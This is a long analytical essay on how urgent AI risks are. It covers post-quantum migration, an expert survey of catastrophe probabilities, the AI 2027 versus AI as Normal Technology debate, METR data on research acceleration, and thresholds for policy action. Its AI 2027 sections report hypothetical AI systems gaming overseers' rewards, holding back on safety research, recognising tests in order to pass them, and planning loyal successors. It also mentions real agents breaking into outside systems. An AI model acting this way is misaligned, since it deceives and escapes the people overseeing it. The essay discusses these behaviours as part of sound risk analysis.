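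Mosca's inequality does not remove every difference. The NCSC called for urgent action but kept its existing timetable, under which the highest-priority systems should migrate by the end of 2030. Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own plans forward by years. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that NIST, the US standards agency, promised a more aggressive timetable for retiring older codes. Perhaps the British deadline was already early enough, or perhaps two young technology companies can migrate faster than a government. The NCSC and the companies may also disagree about *z*. The companies know what their models found, so their haste is some evidence that they think the old codes could fail soon. They may also be hurrying because they would look foolish if a weakness they had discovered were later used against them.

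Outsiders cannot judge *z* well, because nobody who knows the details has named the affected algorithms. Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026) quotes an analysis by Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library. He inferred from the NSA's guidance that 256-bit elliptic curves, a common family of codes, were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought, while RSA, another common code, might serve as a stopgap. Cloudflare's chief executive, whose company had received a briefing, advised people to assume that both were affected.

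This uncertainty matters more to some organisations than to others. The ministry in the example needs 33 years of safety. Hardly anyone would promise that any of the old algorithms will stay safe that long, so the ministry can act without knowing which one has failed. The shop needs only five years, so better information would help it a great deal.

Soghoian warns that a rushed migration will be more expensive and disruptive than a planned one and could take important systems down. He also cites Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, who considers the migration a strategic priority rather than a tactical emergency. An organisation can use Mosca's inequality to find out whether it is late, but not to decide how much to spend, or how many breakdowns to risk, to migrate sooner.

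Most other harms from AI don't involve copying something now and exploiting it later, so *x* is zero and the test compares only the preparation time with the time until the harm, as in the case of Ines, Paul and the power grid. If the NCSC is right that AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure will come within two years, a hospital that needs three years to replace its old equipment is already late.

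### A five-year forecast with and without mitigation

Nobody can look up *z* for AI harms in general. Forecasters usually estimate the probability of a harm within a time window, which may be a few years, a century or a millennium. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland, is one of the broadest recent attempts. It surveyed 272 experts about 24 risks over the five years from late 2025 to late 2030.

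The experts were surveyed using the Delphi method, in which they answered anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and could then revise their own. The three rounds all took place in late 2025. For each risk within their expertise, the experts divided their probability among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something intangible, such as democracy.

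The experts did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations continue what they already do but add no further measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The experts' average probabilities of a catastrophe by late 2030 included these:

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
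|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing unintended goals | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. With mitigation, five still exceeded 10 per cent, including environmental harm at 12 per cent and inequality and unemployment at 11 per cent. None of the 24 fell below 5 per cent.

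The length of the period affects how alarming these figures look. If the yearly chance stayed constant, 21.5 per cent over five years would be about 4.7 per cent over one year and 38 per cent over ten, and all three figures would express the same belief. But the yearly chance may not be constant. If nearly all the danger lay in 2030, a safeguard that took three years to build could still arrive in time for most of it, but if the danger were already high in 2026, there would be no time to build one first. Saeri and colleagues asked only about the whole period, so their figures are consistent with either case.

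MIT's business school published Burnham's article about the study under the title *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, although the experts had rated likelihood and severity, not urgency. Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, was more careful in the article. He said that experts thought these risks deserved attention now, and that the team was not predicting they would definitely happen.

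### What assumed mitigation does to a forecast

An assessor who assumes mitigation will report roughly half the risk of one who doesn't, at least for the risks in the table, though neither is necessarily wrong. Other assessments differ in the same way, often with less warning to the reader. Righetti estimated that AI could raise the yearly chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic to about 1 per cent, assuming nobody added safeguards. Anthropic included the safeguards it had installed when it called the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". A reader who compares the two is therefore partly comparing risk without added safeguards to risk with them.

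The assumption can also change which risk seems to deserve attention first. A government that ranks risks by what remains after mitigation would put environmental harm, at 12 per cent, well above competition between developers, at 7 per cent. Competition would move near the top if the government instead ranked risks by how much mitigation would reduce them, because the experts thought pragmatic measures would lower that risk by about ten percentage points. Ranking by reduction is usually the better guide to spending, but Saeri and colleagues warn that the larger reductions may partly reflect higher starting figures.

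The description of pragmatic mitigations was deliberately short, so that experts would not fix on an arbitrary budget. One expert may have pictured an international treaty and another a few voluntary standards. The difference between the two columns is therefore an average over many imagined policies, not an estimate of the expected benefit of a particular law.

The word "catastrophic" also covers a wide range of harms. Saeri and colleagues placed a million deaths in the same category as a financial loss, but at Righetti's valuation of about $100 billion for 12,000 deaths, the deaths would be about 80 times as bad. One expert could answer 20 per cent with a stock-market crash in mind, and another could give the same answer thinking of a pandemic. Forecasting tournaments that asked about much larger death tolls, such as 800 million, produced far lower probabilities for 2030, between 0.01 and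 0.35 per cent.

The 24 probabilities cannot be added together because the categories overlap. For example, an AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon could count both as a dangerous capability and under weapons. Saeri and colleagues did not ask how likely at least one catastrophe was. They describe the averages as a summary of what experts believe, not as measured frequencies, and note that small changes to the severity scale could move some risks across the 10 per cent line.

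### How old the evidence is

Saeri and colleagues published in June 2026, by which time more than half a year of their five-year window had passed. Assessments that rely on tests of particular AI models have a similar problem, and often a worse one:

| Assessment | Evidence | Published | Age when published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peppin and colleagues | Studies of models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 | December 2024 | 21 and 9 months |
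| National Academies | Biological design tools of 2024 | March 2025 | at least 2 months |
| Brent and McKelvey | Three chatbots from May to July 2024 | December 2025 | 17 to 19 months |
| Hong and colleagues | Chatbots of mid-2025 | February 2026 | about 8 months |

The ages count from the release of the models.

Reassuring findings become outdated more easily than alarming ones. If Brent and McKelvey were right that chatbots from 2024 could guide someone through making a virus, newer chatbots can presumably do so too, unless their developers have blocked it. Llama 3.1, one of the three they questioned, also remains available because it is an open-weight model. But even if Peppin and colleagues' reassuring conclusion about chatbots was correct for the models of 2023 and early 2024, it may not hold for those of December 2026.

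The cryptography findings are unusual because the evidence came from models the public did not yet have. That gives defenders a head start, but outsiders cannot tell how long it is because Anthropic and OpenAI are keeping the exact dates of their discoveries secret. The two companies also point out that American laboratories are not the only ones doing such research.

Relying on old evidence also leaves less time to prepare. Suppose testers examine the best available models in January 2025 and correctly estimate that dangerous models are three years away. Their report appears in July 2026. Its finding of no present danger is still true, but only 18 months remain. If the necessary safeguard takes two years to build, a government that starts on the day of publication will finish six months too late.

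## How fast AI is expected to change the world

An estimate that dangerous models are three years away depends on how fast AI will improve and how soon people will put it to use. In April 2025, two groups who had watched the same progress published very different forecasts of both. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) laid out a month-by-month scenario in which AI surpasses people at every mental task by the end of 2027. Two weeks later, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who both went on to contribute to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published *AI as Normal Technology*, which compared AI to electricity because electricity changed nearly everything but took decades to do it.

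### From automated research to loss of control

*AI 2027* follows an invented American company called OpenBrain. The story rests on a chain of premises:

1. AI companies use AI to do AI research, and by March 2027 OpenBrain has a system that can do any coding task its best engineer can, only faster and more cheaply.
2. Hundreds of thousands of copies of this system speed up research, which produces better systems, which speed it up again.
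3. Within nine months the loop leads to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best human at every mental task.
4. Training rewards the systems for results that look good to overseers who cannot check everything, so the systems end up with aims that differ from those the company wrote down.
5. OpenBrain's staff find signs of this, but a Chinese rival is two months behind, so its leaders are reluctant to stop, and the system plans to make its successor loyal to itself.

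The story then splits into two endings. In one the race continues, and in the other OpenBrain slows down and people stay in control.

Kokotajlo and colleagues put numbers on the loop. Their multiplier compares the speed of progress in AI methods with what it would be if researchers had no help from AI:

| Date in the scenario | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 1.5 |
| Just before January 2027 | 2 |
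| January 2027 | 3 |
| March 2027 | 4 |
| June 2027 | 10 |
| September 2027 | 50 |

Even after AI takes over all the coding in March, the multiplier is only 4, because researchers still have to wait for experiments and need good judgement about which ones to run. It rises steeply later because AI gets better at that judgement too.

The title of *AI 2027* misled many readers. In 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues considered 2027 the most likely single year for AI to match people in general ability, but their median estimates were later, 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen. Lifland said on the AXRP podcast (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that they wanted the scenario to be as plausible as such a detailed story could be, knowing that added detail makes a story less likely to come true. If the scenario's dates turn out to be wrong, that is therefore weak evidence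 against its argument.

### Slow adoption and ordinary control

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is also a chain, but it starts from how organisations take up technology:

1. A new AI method does little good or harm until companies build products with it, people adopt them and organisations rearrange their work around them.
2. Safety, habit, law and the need to learn from real use limit the speed of each step, and a better method does not remove those limits.
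3. What matters is power, the ability to change one's surroundings, and at most real tasks AI alone will not be much more capable than people who use AI.
4. Organisations give a system important work only after it has done less important work reliably, and they can audit it, monitor it, restrict its access and switch it off.
5. Most failures therefore show up while they are still small enough to correct.

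"AI as Normal Technology" draws much of its evidence for gradual change from history. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganize work. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, since developers could not safely let them learn from mistakes on public roads. A widely sold tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

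In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor argued in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that having access to AI is different from using it. They were responding to the objection that a new AI model can reach hundreds of millions of people overnight, whereas a factory owner had to buy motors. They noted that OpenAI had offered its slower "thinking" models in ChatGPT for almost a year, yet fewer than 1 per cent of users chose one on any given day.

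### What the two sides agree on

In July 2025, people from both sides spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini then drafted a joint statement, which became Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025), *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

The dividing line between Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen on one side and Narayanan and Kapoor on the other is strong artificial general intelligence (AGI). They defined this as AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as the best people, and do virtually everything people do faster and more cheaply. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen accepted that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI arrives. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that if anyone builds and deploys it within a decade, their own framework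 will have failed. All five thought it would probably not arrive before 2029. Kokotajlo's median estimate for its arrival had moved back to 2030, Larsen's to 2033 and Lifland's to 2035.

In late 2025, the two sides thus expected much the same from the next three years, but they disagreed about how urgent it was to prepare for what would come afterwards.

Both sides wrote that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, which already looks too cautious. In November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song solved a decades-old problem about finding the cheapest way to connect a network. They verified and simplified the result, but said the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", in a statement quoted by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026). The result is easier to reconcile with *AI 2027* than with Narayanan and Kapoor's view. Narayanan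 and Kapoor could reply that the speed limits they describe matter least in mathematics, because a proof doesn't need a laboratory, patients or a regulator.

### Does AI research speed itself up?

The most direct evidence on the loop comes from METR, a nonprofit organisation that tests AI systems. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), its staff examined confidential material inside the company. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. They saw no bottleneck that would stop it from increasing further. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that this was several months ahead of *AI 2027*. (RSI is recursive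 self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly build better ones.)

METR's figure and the scenario's multiplier measure different things, so METR's must be converted before the two can be compared. The multiplier covers only better methods, which Kokotajlo and colleagues treated as about half of AI progress. The other half comes from more computing power, which grows at its usual rate. If overall progress has doubled, progress in methods must have tripled, since the average of 3 and 1 is 2. The scenario reaches a multiplier of 3 in January 2027, so Anthropic would be about three months ahead of it. The low end of METR's range converts to 1.6, which the scenario passes in the first half of 2026, and the high end converts to 5, which it passes in spring 2027. The evidence therefore fits anything from about six months behind the scenario to six months ahead of it. If part of the speed-up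 has a cause other than AI, Anthropic is further back, but METR's comparison period already included some help from AI, which would put Anthropic further ahead.

Outsiders cannot narrow this range because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping its competitors. METR added that much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in several ways. A year earlier, both sides had agreed in a joint statement in Asterisk that rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous, though only one side expected it.

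Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, is now much more confident that AI will soon fully automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. An explosion requires the speed to keep rising after it doubles. For that, better models must supply more research labour, the extra labour must add to the total research effort, and the extra effort must improve models enough to keep the loop accelerating. METR's findings convinced him that better models greatly increase the supply of research labour. The findings also count against economists who expected a shortage of computing power to prevent any such speed-up, but that shortage could still slow research later, when many AI researchers are waiting to run experiments.

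Urgency depends a good deal on whether research speeds up once or keeps accelerating. Suppose a dangerous ability is six years away at the ordinary pace of research. If research runs twice as fast, the ability arrives in three years. If research runs twice as fast in the first year and four times as fast in the second, it arrives in two. A safeguard that takes three years to build would be just in time in the first case and a year late in the second.

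### Longer tasks, on tests and at work

METR's better-known measure is the task time horizon. Its researchers time skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, then find the task length at which a model succeeds on half of its attempts. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that this length now doubles about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models have reached 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

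Kokotajlo and colleagues, who wrote the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, have called this measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. Their scenario relied on it heavily. The horizon was then doubling about every four months, and *AI 2027* assumed that the trend would keep accelerating until, by March 2027, AI could complete 80 per cent of software tasks that take a person years.

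Growth has been slightly faster than one doubling every four months, but that is still much too slow for the scenario. Going from a horizon of 27 hours to one working year (about 2,000 hours) takes a little over six doublings. At 3.6 months each, public models would reach that horizon in autumn 2028, and they would still succeed at tasks that long only half the time. By this measure the scenario is at least a year and a half too early, though by METR's estimate of research speed it may be on time. Both can be true if AI can double the pace of research well before it can do a year's work alone. Anthropic and its rivals also have stronger models than the public ones, and Kokotajlo and colleagues were always very unsure what horizon full automation of coding would require.

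Narayanan and Kapoor distrust any such extrapolation. They argue that the easier a task is to score, the less it resembles the work that makes a profession difficult. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* gives them some support. It found a clear acceleration on several measures after reasoning models arrived in 2024, but warned that this might not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to verify. METR has begun testing models on such tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor welcomed the new tests and was not surprised by the results. But models are also improving on hard-to-score tasks, so this weakness may not last.

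In *Research acceleration* (November 2026), OpenAI reported how its agents performed on real research tasks given to them by its staff. In October, the agents completed an estimated 46 per cent of two- to four-hour tasks without help, up from 23 per cent in March. They succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

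Models succeed about half the time on everyday research tasks at OpenAI that take two to four hours, so by METR's definition their time horizon on that work is roughly three hours. The best horizon on METR's tests is nine times as long. The comparison is rough, because the models and tasks differ and OpenAI's staff choose what to hand over, but it gives some idea of how much better models do on tests than in everyday work. Both sides agreed in 2025 that there was a gap but disagreed about its size. If it stays at a factor of nine, everyday work lags the tests by just under a year at the current rate of doubling, which would make little difference to the forecast in *AI 2027*. But further doublings on well-defined tasks may not close the gap if the remaining work is different in kind, such as deciding which question to study.

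Evidence of faster research changes one side's views much more than the other's. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, treats self-improvement as a crux. Narayanan and Kapoor do not, because they think the main obstacles to building and using powerful AI lie outside the AI system, where a better design can't remove them. In 2025 they conceded that they were more likely to be wrong if self-improvement happened. Narayanan's July 2026 conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, included a part on why he was not very worried about it. He called the normal-technology framework correct and useful "unless/until there's a discontinuity".

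### Does ability turn quickly into power?

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that people should not become more sympathetic to their view when models disappoint, or more sceptical of it after a breakthrough. This is consistent, since their claim is about AI's impact rather than its ability. It also means that data on adoption can count against their view, but almost no test result can.

Their original essay used figures from August 2024, when 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. The number of users has since grown a great deal, though the French Treasury's economists still described firms' adoption as modest in 2026. Inside OpenAI, by contrast, the median researcher was using $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices by October, or more than half a million dollars over a working year.

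That contrast is consistent with both accounts. It supports Narayanan and Kapoor's point that most organisations change slowly. But the early steps of *AI 2027* need only one AI company to adopt its own product quickly, so slow adoption by hospitals and law firms would not prevent them. An AI company has few of the usual reasons for delay, because its staff understand the tools, need no regulator's permission to use them and can check much of the output. In the scenario, bureaucracy slows the Department of Defense's adoption of AI, while OpenBrain moves ahead quickly.

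The Remote Labor Index tests work closer to that of the wider economy. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid for, and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025 the best agent met that standard on 2.5 per cent of projects. Thirteen months later, in November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 per cent for two other leading models. The 2025 score was therefore a poor guide to whether agents would become useful for paid work.

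For Kokotajlo's side, this is rapid progress on real work, which is harder to dismiss than an exam score. The result is also consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's framework, because a project with a finished brief is the easiest part of a job to hand over, and the index does not measure how many clients have replaced a freelancer. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that Narayanan would significantly change his view if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. An agent that falls short on nearly three-fifths of its projects does not meet that condition, but it is much closer than agents were a year ago.

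Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This result may not contradict the prediction as worded, because Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to an earlier test of this kind, arguing that people often give to charity willingly. But it does undermine their broader premise that trained people are already close to the best possible performance at such tasks.

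An AI with this kind of ability would still have to gain power. *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, another post on the same forum, argues that power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to make many people cooperate. A president, clever or not, is powerful because millions of people accept the government as legitimate. This is a good argument against a story in which a brilliant machine simply outwits everyone, but a weaker one against *AI 2027*, where the AI system gets its power from people who trust it. OpenBrain hands the system the company's cybersecurity and much of its daily operation because the system does them well.

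*AI is Not Normal Technology* argues more directly that slow adoption would not make AI continuous with earlier technologies, though it accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first. The argument seems logically right. Forty years of experience with electric motors can show how long factories take to reorganise, but motors could not do the reorganising, as AI might.

### Can people correct the failures?

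Narayanan and Kapoor expect a badly behaved system to fail early. For example, they argue that no one would give a more important job to a robot that steals paperclips when told to get them "as quickly as possible". They see deceptive behaviour as an engineering problem that developers can study by looking inside a model and can detect with the help of AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor's best example of correction at work is self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and came to lead the industry. Cruise was more aggressive, and lost its licence and then its business. Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax, had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor also give a counterexample. Social media companies arguably neglected safety for years, and regulators were slow to act, partly because it is hard to prove that a recommendation algorithm caused a particular harm, whereas a car crash is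 visible and somebody is clearly responsible for it.

In *AI 2027* the warning signs are more like the evidence about social media. OpenBrain's researchers notice that their system does better at some safety research when they add random noise to its workings, as if it had been holding back on purpose. Their probes also suggest that it is thinking about deception, but the probes are known to give false alarms. Neither finding is proof, and the company could lose its lead if it stopped. The system passes its formal tests because it can tell that they are tests. Real models increasingly recognise tests too, which weakens the assumption that good behaviour in minor jobs predicts good behaviour in important ones. The security incidents of 2026 fit both accounts, since people did discover that AI agents had broken into outside systems, but only afterwards.

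The two sides are closer on this premise than their forecasts suggest. They agreed in 2025 that nobody had solved alignment, the problem of training AI to behave as people intend, and that tests would often miss misaligned behaviour. They also agreed that developers should treat every system as possibly misaligned, and that current AI should not have autonomous control of data centres, weapons or companies. Narayanan and Kapoor think that such restrictions, combined with monitoring and stronger defences in the outside world, can keep AI under control even if alignment remains unsolved. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen think these measures will work for weaker systems but fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman.

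If Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen are right, people have to solve alignment before strong AGI arrives. Their median forecasts in late 2025 put its arrival between five and ten years away, and a median means an even chance that it arrives sooner. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument implies no such deadline, because they think people can keep improving the controls as long as they use the technology.

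## How much evidence is enough to act, and who decides

Two people can expect AI to develop at the same speed, put the same probability on the same harm, and still disagree about whether a government should act. They may differ on the downsides of acting, how bad the harm would be, or how well the proposed measure would work.

### When a small probability is enough

Suppose a measure costs *C* and would completely prevent a harm of size *H*, which otherwise has a probability *p* of happening. A government that acts loses *C* for certain. A government that does nothing loses *H* with probability *p*, so its average loss is *pH*. Acting is therefore better when *pH* > *C*, or

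*p* > *C* / *H*.

A measure is worth taking only if the probability of the harm exceeds the cost of the measure divided by the harm it would avert. In a hypothetical case, a health minister and a finance minister are considering a year of compulsory independent tests for powerful AI models. Both accept their advisers' estimate of a 3 per cent chance that, without the tests, a model will help someone cause a serious disease outbreak that year.

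| | Health minister | Finance minister |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the tests (*C*) | £200 million | £1 billion |
| Harm averted (*H*) | £20 billion | £10 billion |
| Threshold (*C* / *H*) | 1% | 10% |
| Expected harm averted at 3% | £600 million | £300 million |
| Decision | Act | Do not act |

The finance minister has counted the cost of delaying useful products, and the health minister puts a higher value on each life saved. More research on the probability may not help them, because they will disagree if it is anywhere between 1 and 10 per cent.

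If the tests would prevent only half of the expected harm, both thresholds double, to 2 and 20 per cent, and the health minister is still in favour. If they would prevent only a quarter, the health minister's threshold rises to 4 per cent and both ministers should refuse. Disagreement about how well a safeguard works can therefore matter as much as disagreement about the danger.

The rule also assumes that the ministers care only about average losses. Someone who especially wants to avoid a disaster that a country could not recover from would act at a lower probability.

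### Which mistake is worse

A government can make two mistakes. If it acts and the harm would not have happened anyway, it wastes *C*. If it does nothing and the harm happens, it loses *H* but saves *C*, so the mistake costs *H* − *C*. For the health minister, missing a real danger is 99 times as bad as a false alarm (£19.8 billion against £200 million), so a probability of one in 100 is enough to act. For the finance minister, it is nine times as bad, so the threshold is one in ten. Someone who thought the two mistakes equally bad would wait until the harm was more likely than not.

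Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk". Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists cannot avoid weighing it. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has judged the evidence strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner thought a manufacturer should want much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

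The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject anything. They can report a probability and let other people decide what to do about it, which is roughly how the two ministers work with their advisers. Rudner had anticipated this reply, pointing out that a scientist who reports a probability of 3 per cent has already accepted that 3 per cent is about right.

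Heather Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), showed that the problem of deciding how much evidence is enough arises well before scientists reach a conclusion. In one of her examples, pathologists looked at the same slides of livers from rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic pollutant, and counted different numbers of tumours. A pathologist who counts every doubtful slide as a tumour will make dioxin look more dangerous than one who counts none. Douglas thinks scientists may properly consider the consequences of error when deciding how much evidence to ask for, but shouldn't treat the wish that a chemical were safe as evidence that it is.

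When an AI agent doesn't follow an instruction in a test, the record often doesn't show whether it disregarded the instruction or misunderstood it. Testers who count all such cases as disobedience will raise more false alarms, and those who exclude them all will miss more real problems. Publishing the counts with and without these cases would let readers apply their own standard.

### The evidence dilemma

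Bengio and colleagues described an "evidence dilemma" between acting on weak evidence and waiting until it may be too late. The *Preliminary Report* of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) also describes this dilemma.

The panel said evidence lags behind partly because models now get almost perfect scores on a growing number of tests, which therefore can't distinguish a very capable model from an even better one. It also said that developers largely design their own safety tests, and governments mostly see the results developers choose to share. The panel could not yet draw confident conclusions about some subjects, including biological misuse. Even so, it called the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable", and pointed to continued monitoring after release and better incident reporting as ways to address it.

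Governments that recognise the dilemma may still disagree about whether to wait. One that would act on a 1 per cent risk may already have all the evidence it needs, while one that would act only on a 10 per cent risk may not.

Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and a large group of colleagues, including Arvind Narayanan, made a well-known case for high scientific standards in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), and developed it in the journal *Science* in 2025. They want scientific understanding, rather than hype, to guide policy, and they ask governments to concentrate on marginal risk. A rule based on a wrong guess could burden researchers and small companies without reducing the real danger. Rather than simply wait for evidence, they want policy to produce it, for example by making developers more transparent and protecting outside researchers who test models in good faith.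 In 2024 they also asked governments to decide in advance which findings should lead to which responses.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), AI researchers Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell agree that evidence is indispensable, but argue that a very high standard of proof leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. New or hard-to-measure harms will always have less evidence behind them than familiar ones, and AI companies control much of what outsiders could study. They also note that tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s called for more evidence as a way to delay regulation.

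The historical comparison is a fair warning about motives, but it supports only part of the argument Casper and his co-authors make. By the mid-1960s scientists had strong evidence that smoking caused cancer, so the tobacco case is mainly an example of companies disputing good evidence. It is less useful for deciding what to do when the evidence really is thin. They also chose cases in which the alarm turned out to be right, and a list of false alarms might support a different conclusion.

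Their practical proposal is harder to dispute. They want the first AI rules to produce evidence, through requirements such as registering models, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. Such rules can be worth having even for someone who rejects stronger measures. Suppose the ministers' 3 per cent comes from a one-in-five chance that the danger is real, with a 15 per cent probability of an outbreak if it is, and a four-in-five chance that there is no danger. Suppose also that a £20 million reporting scheme would show which is true in time to start the tests. If the danger proved real, the finance minister would want the tests after all, because their expected gain would be £500 million (15 per cent of £10 billion, minus the £1 billion cost). A one-in-five chance of that gain is worth £100 million, five times the price of the scheme.

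Bommasani's and Casper's groups are therefore close on what to do first. They differ more in emphasis, over whether governments are more likely to regulate the wrong thing or to wait too long. Meanwhile, the UN panel found that leading developers had begun to restrict models that exceeded certain risk thresholds, but that the developers had set those thresholds themselves and nobody outside the companies checked them in a standard way.

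### The UN panel in July and September

The UN General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, and its 40 members began work in February 2026. They wrote the *Preliminary Report* in about a month and a half and released it on 1 July 2026. In the panel's press release (2026), co-chair Yoshua Bengio said that science "cannot guarantee" that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. The *Preliminary Report* is worded more narrowly. It finds no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and warns that the gap between AI's abilities and people's methods of managing risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes".

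On 21 September several members seemed to take the opposite view, according to AFP's *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* (2026). A reporter had asked about Jacob Coxon, a former employee of Anthropic and OpenAI, who had said that the people building AI thought it "could kill us all" before the end of 2030. Joelle Barral, a panel member and Google DeepMind executive, answered that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Maria Ressa, the other chair and a Nobel Peace Prize laureate, complained that people treated AI risk as either the end of everything or nothing much. Bengio asked people to separate what scientists know from what they can only plausibly extrapolate.

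The July and September statements do not contradict each other, because the lack of a safety guarantee shows very little about how likely harm is. Nobody can guarantee that an airliner won't crash, either, but people fly because engineers know from long experience that crashes are very rare. No one has a comparable record for advanced AI, so the risk could be tiny or large. A former Google DeepMind engineer's remark that it might already be "too late" to avoid extinction is a much stronger claim than anything in the report.

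The difference in tone is real, however, and it is not simply a difference between July and September. Ressa herself had said in July that the risks to "our species" were too high. On the day its members warned against apocalyptic language, the panel published a brief on an AI security incident, with a press release stating that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling".

The panel's summary of that brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, states that the brief does not estimate the probability or timing of a severe loss of control. The brief still argues that, because such events would be so severe, "risk management requires far greater attention and resources" (quoted in Wright, 2026, *Traditional Safety Measures are ‘Unraveling’ as AI Advances, UN Panel Warns*).

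This argument relies on a lower threshold for action, because *C* / *H* falls as *H* grows. If £1 billion of safeguards would prevent a £1 trillion catastrophe, a probability of one in 1,000 is enough to justify them. But severity lowers only the threshold, so someone who puts the probability at one in a million will still be unpersuaded. The panel's conclusion therefore assumes that the probability is not that low. This assumption may well be right, but it is a judgement of the kind Rudner described, and the panel did not quantify it.

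It also comes close to a recommendation, which the panel tries to avoid. At the July launch, Bengio said that recommendations would politicise the panel's work and make it less able to present evidence, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations. Other UN officials are not restricted in this way. Secretary-General António Guterres told governments at the launch not to wait, and in September the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, called on states and AI companies to act urgently, according to AFP's *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI* (2026). So a headline that "the UN" wants urgent action may have nothing to do with the scientific panel.

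### Consensus and independence

A week after the *Preliminary Report* came out, *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) made two main criticisms. The first was that the panel had obscured disagreement. Its mandate is to document both scientific consensus and disagreement, but it presented a "broad consensus" and noted only that no member need endorse every point. Readers can't tell which findings the members disputed, how many objected, or what share of them had to agree.

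Ressa had defended the process at the launch. Forty scientists who must agree do not drift towards the most alarming claim, she said, so the report was "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". Her argument is only partly convincing, because negotiation removes contested claims of every kind and may have removed reassuring ones too. If so, the report is closer to the middle of the members' views than to the floor. The panel did record some disagreements in the wider research. For instance, forecasts of AI's economic effects differed by a factor of ten or more, and young Americans in jobs exposed to AI had lost ground while Danish data showed almost no effect on employment, hours or wages.

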